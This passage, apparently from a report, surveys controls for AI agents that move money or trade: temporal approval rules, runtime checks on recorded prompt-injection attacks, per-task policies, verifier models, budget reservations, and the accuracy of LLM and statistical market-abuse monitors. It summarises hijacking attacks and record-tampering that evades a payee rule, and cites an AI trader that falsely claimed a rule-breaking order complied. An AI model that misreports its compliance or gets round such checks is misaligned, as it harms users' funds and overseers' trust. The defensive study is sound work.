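|---|---|---|
| Approval | No payment without an earlier approval | pay(i) → ◆ approved(i) |
| Separation | No payment by the party that approved it | pay(b, i) → ¬◆ approved(b, i) |
| Payee limit | No payee receives more than \$5,000 within 24 hours | pay(p) → (sum of y over all n with ◆₂₄ pay(n, p, y)) ≤ 5,000 |

Here i is an invoice, b the party that acts, p the payee, n the payment's number and y its amount. Each formula shows only the fields its rule uses, and it must hold at every moment. Without the payment number, the sum would count two payments of the same amount to the same payee as one. The operator includes the present, so the total includes the payment under review.

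Software does not have to search the whole history at each request. For the approval rule, it keeps one yes-or-no value per invoice and updates it after every event:

approved so far = approved just now, or approved so far at the previous event.

The separation rule also needs the approver's name, and the payee limit needs the recent payments.

Suppose agents A and B handle invoice 7, a supplier's bill for \$3,000.

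| Time | Event | Verdict | Stored approver of invoice 7 | Stored payments to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | B asks to pay invoice 7 | Block (approval) | None | \$0 |
| 10:00 | A approves invoice 7 | Recorded | A | \$0 |
| 11:00 | A asks to pay it | Block (separation) | A | \$0 |
| 12:00 | B asks to pay it | Allow | A | \$3,000 at 12:00 |
| 13:00 | B asks to pay it again | Block (payee limit) | A | \$3,000 at 12:00 |

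Blocked requests leave the total unchanged because no money moved.

The last payment, a duplicate, was blocked only because it took the total over the limit. Once an invoice has been approved, the "once in the past" condition stays true, so a duplicate payment still satisfies the approval and separation rules. A duplicate of a \$2,000 invoice would have brought the total to \$4,000 and gone through. To stop duplicates reliably, the company needs a fourth rule that forbids paying the same invoice twice.

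### Fixed rules on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules of this kind on existing recordings of AI agents. Most came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, messaging and banking tasks while outsiders use text to try to hijack them. The others came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks whose steps look harmless one at a time. The researchers ran no agents themselves, but converted the recordings into event logs and checked them against the rules. For the STAC attacks, they used MonPoly, an existing program for temporal formulas.

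Five general rules required an earlier approval for risky actions: deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending information out, and changing settings or devices.

| Recordings | Share flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| 123 harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 29.3% |
| 483 STAC attacks | 71.8% |

These rules hardly used the history. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. The approval rule therefore flags every payment, as would a check that looked at each payment alone. On the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing cases for human review, not for blocking.

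The missing approvals are a fault of the attack data. The researchers also examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. But those recordings contain no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not use them to measure a detection rate.

One rule checks payees against the transaction history. It flags a transfer only if the payee has not already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent has read.

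| Banking rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any transfer without an approval | 79.2% | 44% (11 of 25) |
| Flag only transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24% (6 of 25) |

Twenty-five harmless runs is a very small sample, but the payee rule also helped in a larger set, removing 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs with various models.

The payee rule also gave attackers a reason to tamper with the record. When the researchers planted false payee entries in the runs that the rule had flagged, up to 94% of the banking alerts disappeared. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. None of the planted entries evaded this version. Without planted entries, the two versions flagged exactly the same number of attacks and harmless runs, so a test without tampering would have shown no difference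 between them.

Neither version would have stopped the manufacturer's payment in the invented invoice case, because the agent had already changed the supplier's file and a lookup on Friday would have returned the new account. Stopping it would have required a rule about how recently the entry changed. Kekatos and colleagues could not test timed rules on the attack recordings, because none contains real timestamps. They tested such rules on logs they wrote themselves. Those tests show that MonPoly can apply a 24-hour limit, but they don't measure how much misconduct the limit would catch.

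Even fixed rules depend on correct event labels. The researchers' software searched tool names for words that suggest an approval. One search term, "ack" (for "acknowledge"), also matched "Slack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later alert in that run. Anyone with the list of search terms could have found this mistake. Fixing it and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms.

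### Rules that a model writes for one task

A fixed rule applies to every task, so it cannot adapt to the user's request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which a language model writes a separate policy for each request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. If the only safeguard is a list of permitted tools, the list has to include the tool that sends money, so the agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. It then permits a transfer only if the past week's transactions include the recipient as a sender and include the amount.

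A policy generator reads the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts, then writes the permitted sequences of tool calls. It does not read emails or web pages, so hostile text in them cannot influence it. An enforcer turns the policy into an automaton and checks each tool call against it, storing the agent's position in the sequence and the data from earlier calls. If the policy contains one transfer, the position moves past it once the refund has gone out, so the enforcer blocks the duplicate payment that "once in the past" let through.

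The user can also delegate the details, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In that case, Sapien writes the rest of the policy only after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy.

A policy can't be more precise than the request. If Anna sent \$40 last week and Ben sent \$900, Sapien would allow a refund to either, because the request doesn't specify whom to refund. A policy that checked the recipient and the amount separately would even allow a \$900 refund to Anna, so the policy must check both against the same transaction.

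In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. Besides AgentDojo, they used Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications.

| Attacks | Blocked by a list of tools | Blocked by Sapien |
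|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon: 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon: subset of 40 attacks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs anyway. Most attacks that Sapien allowed depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report, which exact rules cannot check. Others got through because the policy was too loose. For example, one policy limited which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not whom the payment could go to.

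Depending on the model, agents with Sapien finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. Some of these failures came from reading the request too literally. In one case, the user called their rent a "standing order", but the bank's data listed it as a one-time payment, so the policy blocked the update.

Sapien was not designed to catch misconduct spread over several tasks. Each policy covers a single task, so an agent that makes three \$90 purchases in three tasks starts with a new policy each time. Enforcing a daily limit requires a separate counter. Sapien also does not evaluate the user's request, so if a user tells an agent to trade between two accounts, the policy will permit those trades.

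### A model that judges the whole conversation

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves more of the judgement to a model. Before deployment, a model converts a company's written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Each time the user writes, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and the tool results so far. It finds the first unfinished step of each open request and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. Ordinary software stores the position in the graph between turns.

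The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62% on average. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the order of steps matters most. The share there rose from 19% to 61%, compared with 60% to 61% in retail.

On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, most of the improvement came from the separate verifier. An agent without guidance succeeded in all four attempts on 25% of the tasks. Giving the agent the graph to follow on its own raised this to 33%, and adding the verifier raised it to 68%.

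PolicyGuard, an earlier system that reads the conversation only when the agent proposes a change, did better than PolicyGuide at simply refusing forbidden changes. It handled every airline task of this kind correctly in all four attempts, while PolicyGuide did so for 92% of them. PolicyGuide did better when simulated users made false claims to obtain a forbidden change. These users succeeded in 9% of attempts against PolicyGuide, 13% against PolicyGuard and 20% against an agent without a guard.

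PolicyGuide in its present form is a weak check on payments. It removes the first unauthorised change after each user message, then lets further ones through until the user writes again. If the verifier fails, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues warn against using PolicyGuide as the only control for high-stakes actions. It costs about 40 cents per conversation, more than the average x402 payment of 32 cents.

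### Cost, errors and who can audit the rules

A company can also have a model draft fixed rules and a person correct them. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) did this for three benchmarks. It took a few hours for each and produced sets of 24 to 41 formulas. One formula requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

Across 207 tasks and four models, SOTERIA's agents broke none of these rules. But the system blocked calls using the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, so an error in a formula would not have appeared in the count. The researchers found and corrected wrongly written and missing rules while auditing their results.

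| Approach | Cost | Typical errors | Who can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write fixed rules | Hours of work, then well under a millisecond per check | Missing rules, wrongly labelled events | Anyone who can read the formulas and rerun the log |
| A model drafts fixed rules and people correct them (SOTERIA) | A few hours per set of rules, plus planning costs for each task | Mistakes that the reviewer misses | The same people, once for each set of rules |
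| A model writes rules for each task (Sapien) | Between 43 and 148 seconds per task on average, then under a millisecond for an ordinary check | Rules too loose or too tight for the task | Anyone who can read the policy, but normally only after it has run |
| A model judges the conversation (PolicyGuide) | About 40 cents per conversation | Misjudged steps, false claims that it accepts | A reviewer can read the graph and the stated reasons, but cannot derive the verdict from them |

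Being able to repeat a verdict matters in a dispute. Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC log through their own checker and three established monitoring engines, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. An auditor can likewise rerun a company's log through another checker to confirm that its gate applied its rule correctly, but can only form a second opinion on a model's judgement.

These approaches can also be combined. A company could enforce spending limits and separation of duty with fixed rules, let a model narrow permissions further for each task, and use a model to raise alerts based on the conversation. The model could then add restrictions but not lift limits.

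### Certificates

Another proposal blocks actions until they are approved, whereas the usual default is to allow them unless a check finds a problem. *NumTrace* (2026), a study of the numbers in financial agents' answers, describes work by Liu and colleagues in which agents execute only sequences of actions that a checker has certified against a policy, so nothing runs if the checker fails.

A certificate is useful only if it covers the exact action. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a payment file that needs two approvers. Both approvals must refer to the same digest, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone changes an amount after the first approval, the digest changes and the approvals no longer match. *FinVerify* (2026), which checks numerical claims by financial agents, leaves certificates for actions to future work. Those certificates would also be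 tied to the evidence and the policy version.

The permission must also work only once. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small test system for this in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. The researchers, who work for a security company, present the result as a check of their design, not as evidence that it is ready for production. They also point out that a valid certificate does not prove the evidence behind it is true. In the manufacturer's case, a certificate could correctly confirm that the payment matched the account on file.

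### Two requests at the same moment

A correct rule can still fail if two requests arrive together. The purchasing agent that Kurady and colleagues describe is allowed to spend up to \$250 a day. Suppose it has spent \$180 and sends two \$60 requests at the same moment through different systems. If each system counts only the \$180 already spent, both will approve their requests and the day's total will reach \$300.

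| Step | Request 1 | Request 2 | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks read the total | 180 + 60 = 240, allow | 180 + 60 = 240, allow | \$180 |
| The first payment settles | Paid | Waiting | \$240 |
| The second payment settles | Paid | Paid | \$300 |

Both calculations are right, but each leaves out the other request. With ten simultaneous requests, the total would reach \$780. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "stale authorization", meaning that the facts behind a decision change before the action takes effect. An authorization also becomes stale if a supplier's bank details change between the check and the payment.

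*APEX* (2026) describes a system for agent payments whose budget rule can have this flaw. Its check adds the new request to the payments that the agent has already settled or used, so the sum would leave out a payment that the check has approved but that has not settled yet.

As with records that arrive late, the solution is to reserve the money before approving the request. The gate keeps two totals, the amount spent and the amount reserved, and allows a request for x dollars only if

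spent + reserved + x ≤ limit.

If the request passes, the gate adds x to the reserved amount in the same uninterrupted step as the check. For the first request, 180 + 0 + 60 = 240, so the gate allows it and reserves \$60. For the second, 180 + 60 + 60 = 300, so the gate blocks it. If the first payment settles, the \$60 moves from reserved to spent. If it fails, the gate releases the \$60 and the agent can try the other purchase again.

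*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this method of checking and reserving to O'Neil's 1986 work on databases. Checking and reserving must be one step, because otherwise two requests could both pass the check before either made its reservation. When several limits apply, such as a daily and a monthly limit, the gate must check and reserve under all of them together, as *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agent payments, requires.

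*Token Budgets* (2026) measured the difference using budgets for language model use. Three calls that each used 23 units ran at the same time under a limit of 60. With an ordinary check, they used a total of 69 units in every one of 30 runs. With a reservation and a lock, which makes the calls wait their turn, they never exceeded the limit in 30 runs. The study also catalogues 63 real cases in which agents overran their budgets, 11 of which involve this kind of simultaneous delegation.

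Reservations can make the gate refuse actions unnecessarily, because it must reserve the most that an action could use. In the same experiment, each call was estimated at 31 units but used only 23. A gate that reserves 31 units for one call has only 29 left and must refuse the next, although both would have fitted within the limit.

The gate must also hold the money reserved for an x402 payment until the payment settles or the signed authorisation expires. For a limit order, it must hold the money until the order has traded or the exchange has confirmed the cancellation. If a time-out leaves it unclear whether an action happened, *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that tracks agents' use of computing resources, counts the full reserved amount as used unless it has a better measurement. Applied to money, this rule is more likely to wrongly refuse a later payment than to wrongly allow one.

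Dividing the budget among agents avoids the need for a shared counter. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a helper agent's allowance from the budget of the agent that delegates to it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a helper. Division can also leave money unused. If two agents split the remaining \$70 equally, neither can make a \$60 purchase, although the undivided budget would cover it.

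### When to block and when to alert

The early steps of a forbidden sequence may be innocent, so a company has to decide at which step to intervene. In the manufacturer's case, blocking changes of bank details like Tuesday's would obstruct every supplier that really has changed banks. An alert on Tuesday disrupts little and gives someone three days to phone the supplier. The gate can then hold Friday's payment if nobody has confirmed the change.

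Alerts alone often come too late. In the successful AgentDojo attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, their general rules raised an alert before the final harmful step in 52% of cases, only at that step in 18%, and never in 30%. The early alerts came a median of one tool call ahead. In STAC, where attacks are designed to do their harm in the last step, 12% triggered an early alert and 61% triggered one at the last step. A person who reads alerts once an hour could not have stopped most of these attacks unless the software paused until that person responded.

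Blocking the last step of a trade can itself cause a loss. Suppose an agent buys ether on one exchange to sell it at a higher price on another. If a gate blocks the sale, the firm is left with ether whose price may fall. It is better to check both orders before the agent places the first. SOTERIA takes this approach for office and customer service tasks, checking the agent's whole plan before the agent uses any tool. A trading plan can still fail because prices move, so the firm also needs a safe way to close the position.

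Wrongful blocks are especially harmful for payments because the agent seldom has another way to finish the task. Of 388 AgentDojo runs with Sapien, 20 included a blocked action, and 11 of those 20 failed. Most of the blocks stopped a change the user had asked for, such as a new amount for a scheduled payment. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, where another route is often available, the agent recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry.

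Whether to block depends on the probability of misconduct and on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a flagged payment is misconduct, L the loss if it goes through, and W the cost of wrongly holding a legitimate payment. Allowing the payment costs q × L on average, and holding it costs (1 − q) × W. Holding is cheaper when

q > W / (W + L).

Suppose a wrongful hold costs \$30 in staff time and delay.

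| Flagged payment | Loss if misconduct goes through | Hold if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| \$4,200, irreversible | \$4,200 | 0.7% |
| \$4,200, of which the company can expect to recover 95% | \$210 | 12.5% |
| \$0.32, irreversible | \$0.32 | 98.9% |

Final settlement therefore makes it worth acting on much weaker evidence. It also determines when the check must run. For an x402 payment, the check must finish before the wallet signs, because the seller can submit the signed authorisation without asking the agent again.

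Payments can also usually wait longer than orders. An invoice due in 30 days can wait a minute for Sapien to write a policy, or a day for a phone call. The price may move while a market order waits, so the company has to prepare its rules for orders in advance and run only the fast checks at the moment of trading.

Having a person review a 32-cent payment costs far more than the payment itself. An automatic limit that reserves the amount of each payment before it goes through can cap the total loss from such small payments. A monitor can then search thousands of them for patterns, such as money that keeps returning to the same wallet.

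## How accurate detectors are

A monitor that searches thousands of payments will flag some legitimate ones and miss some illicit ones. To measure these errors, researchers need data in which they already know which payments are illicit. Real transaction histories rarely include this information, so most published scores, including those for the laundering detectors described earlier, come from simulations.

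*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent AI models as market monitors: GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek. The test set, ReguBench, has 900 marked records from 225 synthetic trading scenarios. Half of the marked records belong to a manipulation pattern. The monitor classifies each marked record after reading it and up to four records before it and four after it. Each record contains a time, an account, a side (buy or sell), a quantity, a price and, where available, the order's status.

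The researchers compared the models with two simpler detectors. One was a set of hand-written rules, such as flagging any large cancelled order. The other was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It used 17 measurements of the same nine or fewer records and learned its weights from 900 labelled examples in separate scenarios. The AI models received a short description of each pattern but no examples.

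| Pattern, as the simulator defines it | F1, four AI models | F1, hand-written rules | F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading: one account buys and sells similar quantities | 66.7–73.4% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Spoofing: large orders, then cancellations | 74.9–83.5% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Pump-and-dump: coordinated buying, then selling | 36.6–71.4% | 51.8% | 76.8% |
| Churning: repeated trading with little net change | 65.2–80.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
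| Marking the close: large trades near the end of a period | 52.5–70.5% | 53.1% | 100% |
| Overall | 60.6–70.9% | 70.0% | 89.2% |

The models' F1 scores are weaker than they look. When half the records are positive, a program that flags every record scores 66.7%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Astra (60.6%) and Flash (62.4%) scored below that, and Kimi, the best of the four, was only about four points above it. F1 does not penalise indiscriminate flagging much on such a set. Kimi caught 91.7% of the positive records, but only 59.5% of its alerts were right. Claude Fable had almost the same F1 (70.0%), with a precision and a recall of about 75% each.

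Some mistakes came from attributing one account's behaviour to another. In one window, an account repeatedly bought and sold 300 shares, but the marked record was a different account's purchase of 29 shares. Kimi and Flash flagged that purchase as wash trading, while Astra and Claude Fable correctly cleared it.

Logistic regression had an advantage that a real monitor would lack, because the simulator generated each pattern in only one way, for both the training and the test scenarios. The label for marking the close depends on a period boundary that was hidden from every detector, yet logistic regression classified all of those records correctly. Some visible feature must have distinguished them, and only a detector trained on labelled examples could learn which. The gap of 18 to 29 points between the models and logistic regression therefore reflects differences in both method and training.

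The wash trading test is also narrower than the legal definition. Each record names one account but not the counterparty or the owner, so a monitor cannot determine whether the trade changed who bears the risk. The graph methods for wash trading need that missing information as input. A window of nine records is too short for most of the patterns in this report. On a busy exchange, thousands of records would separate the 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. trades in the invented case.

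### Names, wording and summaries

In the original scenarios, account names contained clues to the accounts' roles. When Luo and colleagues replaced these names with neutral ones and left the trades unchanged, every model did worse.

| Model | F1 with role-revealing names | F1 with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 70.0% |
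| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% |

The models had relied partly on the names, which a manipulator doesn't have to supply. People who evaluate monitors on simulated data should check for such clues first, because a score of 83.5% would have made this monitor look usable. All the results in the first table come from the neutral version.

Accuracy also depended on how the instructions were written. With the same records, one rearranged and rephrased version lowered Claude Fable's F1 by about 8 points, and another raised it by 2. Giving the models the 17 measurements that logistic regression used did not reliably help, and Claude Fable's F1 fell by 3.5 points. The measurements alone do not explain why logistic regression did better, because the models could not use them to make better decisions without training.

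### A model that checks an AI trader

The study also had AI models trade. Each started with \$100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten days under one of five sets of rules, such as a ban on trading at a price more than 10% away from the previous close. Software checked every order and rejected invalid ones. The average share of rejected orders was 8.9% for Astra, 11.5% for Claude Fable and 18.9% for Kimi. Flash completed too few sessions for a comparable figure. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of those counts as zero rejections.

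One case from V4 Pro, an older DeepSeek model, shows why a monitor should not rely on a trader's explanation. The model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", and then submitted a sale at that price, stating that the order complied with every rule.

Luo and colleagues took 256 of V4 Pro's orders, half of which the software had rejected, and asked the four newer models whether each order should go through. The instructions warned the monitor not to treat the trader's explanation as authoritative. Claude Fable's results changed sharply with the information it received:

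| What Claude Fable received | Invalid orders it accepted |
|---|---|
| Rules, account balances and order | 8 of 128 (6.25%) |
| The same, plus the trader's explanation | 19 of 128 (14.84%) |
| The same, plus the explanation and an instruction to check each limit | 2 of 128 (1.56%) |

The model did not reject any valid orders in these comparisons, so the instruction to check did not simply make it stricter. Neither the explanation nor the instruction had a clear effect on the other three models. The study did not test the instruction with the explanation left out, so hiding the explanation might work even better.

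All of the wrongly accepted orders had failed a test of cash, holdings or leverage, which ordinary software can calculate exactly. Flash still accepted 14% of the invalid orders when the researchers showed it that the software had already rejected them. A company has little reason to use a model to check rules that a program can compute.

### When misconduct is rare

Half of the records in ReguBench are positive. In a real transaction history the share is far smaller, and that changes what an alert means. Let r be the detector's recall, f the share of harmless records that it flags, and q the share of records that are misconduct. Then

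precision = r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q)).

Logistic regression had a precision and a recall of 90.4% each. Given 1,000 bad and 1,000 harmless records, it would flag 904 of the bad ones. Because 90.4% of its alerts are correct, it would raise 1,000 alerts in total, 96 of them on harmless records. So f, the share of harmless records it flags, is about 9.6%.

Now suppose that one record in 1,000 is bad, roughly the rate in the high-rate version of the simulated laundering data. A million records contain 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The same detector finds 904 of the bad records and flags about 95,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are right. The other detectors do worse:

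| Detector | Bad records found, of 1,000 | Harmless records flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 904 | 95,900 | 0.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 722 | 184,000 | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 753 | 249,000 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 917 | 624,000 | 0.1% |

These numbers are illustrative, because the published precision and recall are averages over 45 groups of 20 records, which don't give the exact number of false alarms, and because real records would differ from simulated ones. These details don't change the size of the problem, though. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same recall, logistic regression could flag no more than about one harmless record in 1,100, roughly a hundredth of the rate implied by its published results.

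If a reviewer needed ten minutes per alert, the 96,800 alerts in the best case would take about 16,000 hours, or a year's work for nine people. x402 processes a million payments in a little over two days, at the average rate that Ling and colleagues found.

A company can reduce the load of false alerts by raising the cut-off, but it will miss more cases. Logistic regression flagged a record when the estimated probability reached 50%, which is a natural cut-off for a test set that is half positive but far too low when misconduct is rare. The earlier interbank results show the same trade-off.

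Running the alerts through a second detector can also help if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it were equally accurate, it would keep 817 of the 904 true alerts and about 9,200 of the false ones, which would raise precision to 8%. The gain would be smaller if both detectors read the same nine records, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A check that uses different information, such as who owns the accounts or whether the supplier confirmed its new bank details, is more likely to separate the cases that the first detector confused.

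### Alerts in banks

Banks have struggled with false alerts for years. FinTech Global's *Why AI is becoming essential for AML in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by Wipro, an IT services company, that 90% to 95% of alerts from older anti-money-laundering systems are false. This is an industry figure, and the companies that quote it often sell replacements for those systems.

A large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, according to the software vendor Napier AI's summary of a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Sixty of the alerts led to an investigation, and nine, or about one in 780, led to a suspicious activity report, the form US banks use to tell the authorities about possible crime.

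None of these figures strictly measures precision, because a bank's decision to close an alert or file a report does not prove whether a crime occurred. Banks also have an incentive to report when in doubt, since they can be penalised for failing to report but seldom for reporting too much.

Alerts that survive review become reports that authorities must then review. US institutions filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a record and almost 8% more than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. PYMNTS reported that John Hurley, the US Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said reports should give law enforcement the most useful information and not overwhelm the system. Axelsen and colleagues note that Danish institutions submitted over 80,000 reports in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up. They cite benchmarks of about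 two hours of work for an average report and up to 21 hours for a complex one.

Raising reporting thresholds has the same drawback as raising a detector's cut-off. The GAO cites a FinCEN analysis which found that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports and 21% fewer suspicious activity reports. However, some of the missing reports might have been useful to investigators.

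Detection systems are hard to compare because they count different things. Axelsen and colleagues' Danish prototype raised 3,055,724 alerts, nearly four for each sale of a digital collectible, because one sale could trigger alerts for the buyer, the seller and several types of risk. Only 4.5% of sales were suspicious. A vendor that merges such alerts into one case per sale can advertise a large drop in alerts without having improved detection.

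### Why nobody knows how much detectors miss

Confirmed cases of market manipulation are scarce. The FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, received 3,806 reports of suspicious transactions and orders in 2025. Only 679 of them concerned market manipulation, and nearly all the others concerned insider dealing. Those 679 reports cover several kinds of manipulation in several markets, so a developer who wants to train a detector for one pattern in one market may find a few dozen examples, most of them unconfirmed.

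The known cases are also a biased sample. ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions* cites an FCA finding that over 70% of market abuse investigations start from firms' reports. Firms mostly report what their existing systems or staff were looking for, so a new detector trained on these cases learns from the kinds of misconduct that earlier methods caught. For example, the spoofing model in Trading Technologies' *Trade Surveillance* (2026) learns from past regulatory cases and scores each alert from 1 to 100 by its similarity to them. The company presents the score as a way to find the alerts most likely to attract a regulator's attention, which is a different goal from finding all spoofing.

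The bias can be large. Suppose there were 100 real cases last year and the old system found 60. A new detector trained on cases like these recognises 57 of the 60 but none of the 40 that went undetected. Its measured recall is 95% (57 of the 60 known cases), but its true recall is 57% (57 of all 100).

Missed cases are so rare that a firm cannot practically find them by investigating a random sample of the records its detector did not flag. In the example with a million records, logistic regression misses 96 bad records among the roughly 903,000 it does not flag, or one in 9,400. A sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. To expect to find ten, the firm would have to investigate about 94,000 records, nearly as many as the detector flagged. Precision is much easier to estimate, because reviewers investigate alerts anyway.

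Low numbers of reports can also mean that surveillance is not working. In January 2025, 279 of the 308 reports to the FCA concerned shares and four concerned foreign exchange. ACA Group writes that firms still underreport in fixed income and foreign exchange, so the difference probably reflects how closely firms monitor each market as well as how much misconduct occurs there. Global Trading's *FCA: Firms must be ‘vigilant’ about market abuse surveillance failures* covers the regulator's review of how nine investment banks tested their alerts for front-running (trading ahead of a client's order). The FCA had learned that some alerts did not work as firms assumed because of faulty set-up, bugs or inaccurate data. A broken alert produces no false positives, so a firm that doesn't test it could mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of misconduct.

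### Normal activity is changing

Many detectors learn what ordinary customers do and flag whatever is unusual, instead of looking for a defined pattern. Most of the transaction histories they learn from come from people and older trading programs, so an honest AI agent can look very suspicious.

Suppose the accounts at a payment company average 20 payments a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and the detector flags any account more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 65 payments a day. An agent that buys a price quote every minute makes 1,440 payments a day, so the detector will flag it, and every other agent like it, every day.

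Fixed rules can also produce false alarms. The hand-written detector in ReguBench flags an account that trades a lot with little net change, and an account with a nearby order on the opposite side of similar size and price. Both descriptions fit a legitimate market-making agent. About 80% of that detector's alerts were correct in the simulated records, but the figure would fall on an exchange where many accounts belonged to such agents. New wallets were a frequent trigger in the Danish prototype, so a platform that opens a new wallet for each agent would set off that alert constantly.

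Retraining on recent data solves part of the problem but can make some misconduct harder to detect. If most accounts in the new data belong to agents, 1,440 payments a day becomes normal, and an agent that passes money back and forth at that speed no longer stands out. Separate baselines for people and agents would be better, but they require knowing which accounts agents control, and few agents identify themselves. Even then, behavior that is routine for one agent may be unusual for another, since data-buying and market-making agents have little in common except their speed.

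Some firms' surveillance was already lagging behind their trading before AI agents became common. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* summarises an August 2025 review in which the regulator found that some firms had not updated their surveillance enough to match the scale and complexity of their trading. Some had no formal procedure for investigating alerts.

A detector's accuracy score can also become outdated because offenders adapt once the method is public, as *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) warns about its own open method. That system's high scores can reflect legitimate volatility, and the paper leaves measuring false positives under different market conditions to future work. The paper also notes that publicly labelling an asset as manipulated can move its price, so a false alert can do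 harm outside the compliance department.

### AI in present surveillance

Firms are adopting AI for surveillance faster than evidence of its accuracy is growing. *7 in 10 global regulatory leaders say AI boom will drive new compliance risks* (2026) reports a survey of 300 compliance managers by the vendor eflow. In the survey, 16% said their firms had fully deployed AI in trade surveillance, 31% were introducing it in specific areas, and 24% planned to do so within two years. The remaining 29% had no formal strategy or did not intend to use it.

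Deutsche Bank is working with Google Cloud on AI agents that look for anomalies in orders, trades and price movements and pass them to a compliance officer, according to PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading*, which relays a Bloomberg report of February 2026. Bank executives mentioned in the article believe that AI surveillance could cut false positives by as much as 40%, though this is an expectation rather than a measurement. Such a reduction would matter more for costs than for how likely an alert is to be correct. If 95 of every 100 alerts are false, removing 40% of the false ones leaves 57 false alerts and five true ones, so 92% are still false. In the example with a million records, the same reduction would raise the share of correct alerts from 0.9% to 1.5%.

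Regulators also use AI. Chakraborty and Bhatia, in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*, describe how India's securities regulator, Sebi, compares promotional posts on social media with trading activity to find possible pump-and-dump schemes. This combines messages and trades, the two kinds of record that the MOON episode required. Sebi also began action against a JPMorgan Chase unit, partly because of an AI-generated alert, six days after Sebi's systems flagged activity in a new closing auction. Sebi has since lifted a trading ban on the unit and the investigation continues, so the case is evidence that the systems are fast, but not yet that they are accurate.

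An early version of Sebi's in-house tool had trouble with language models that made things up. Social media data adds another risk, because bots write some of the posts and could feed the system false signals. Officials must still review the AI's output and make sure that any decision can withstand legal scrutiny. For the United States, Mondaq's *Can The SEC Use AI To Detect Insider Trading?* likewise stresses that an algorithmic alert is not proof.
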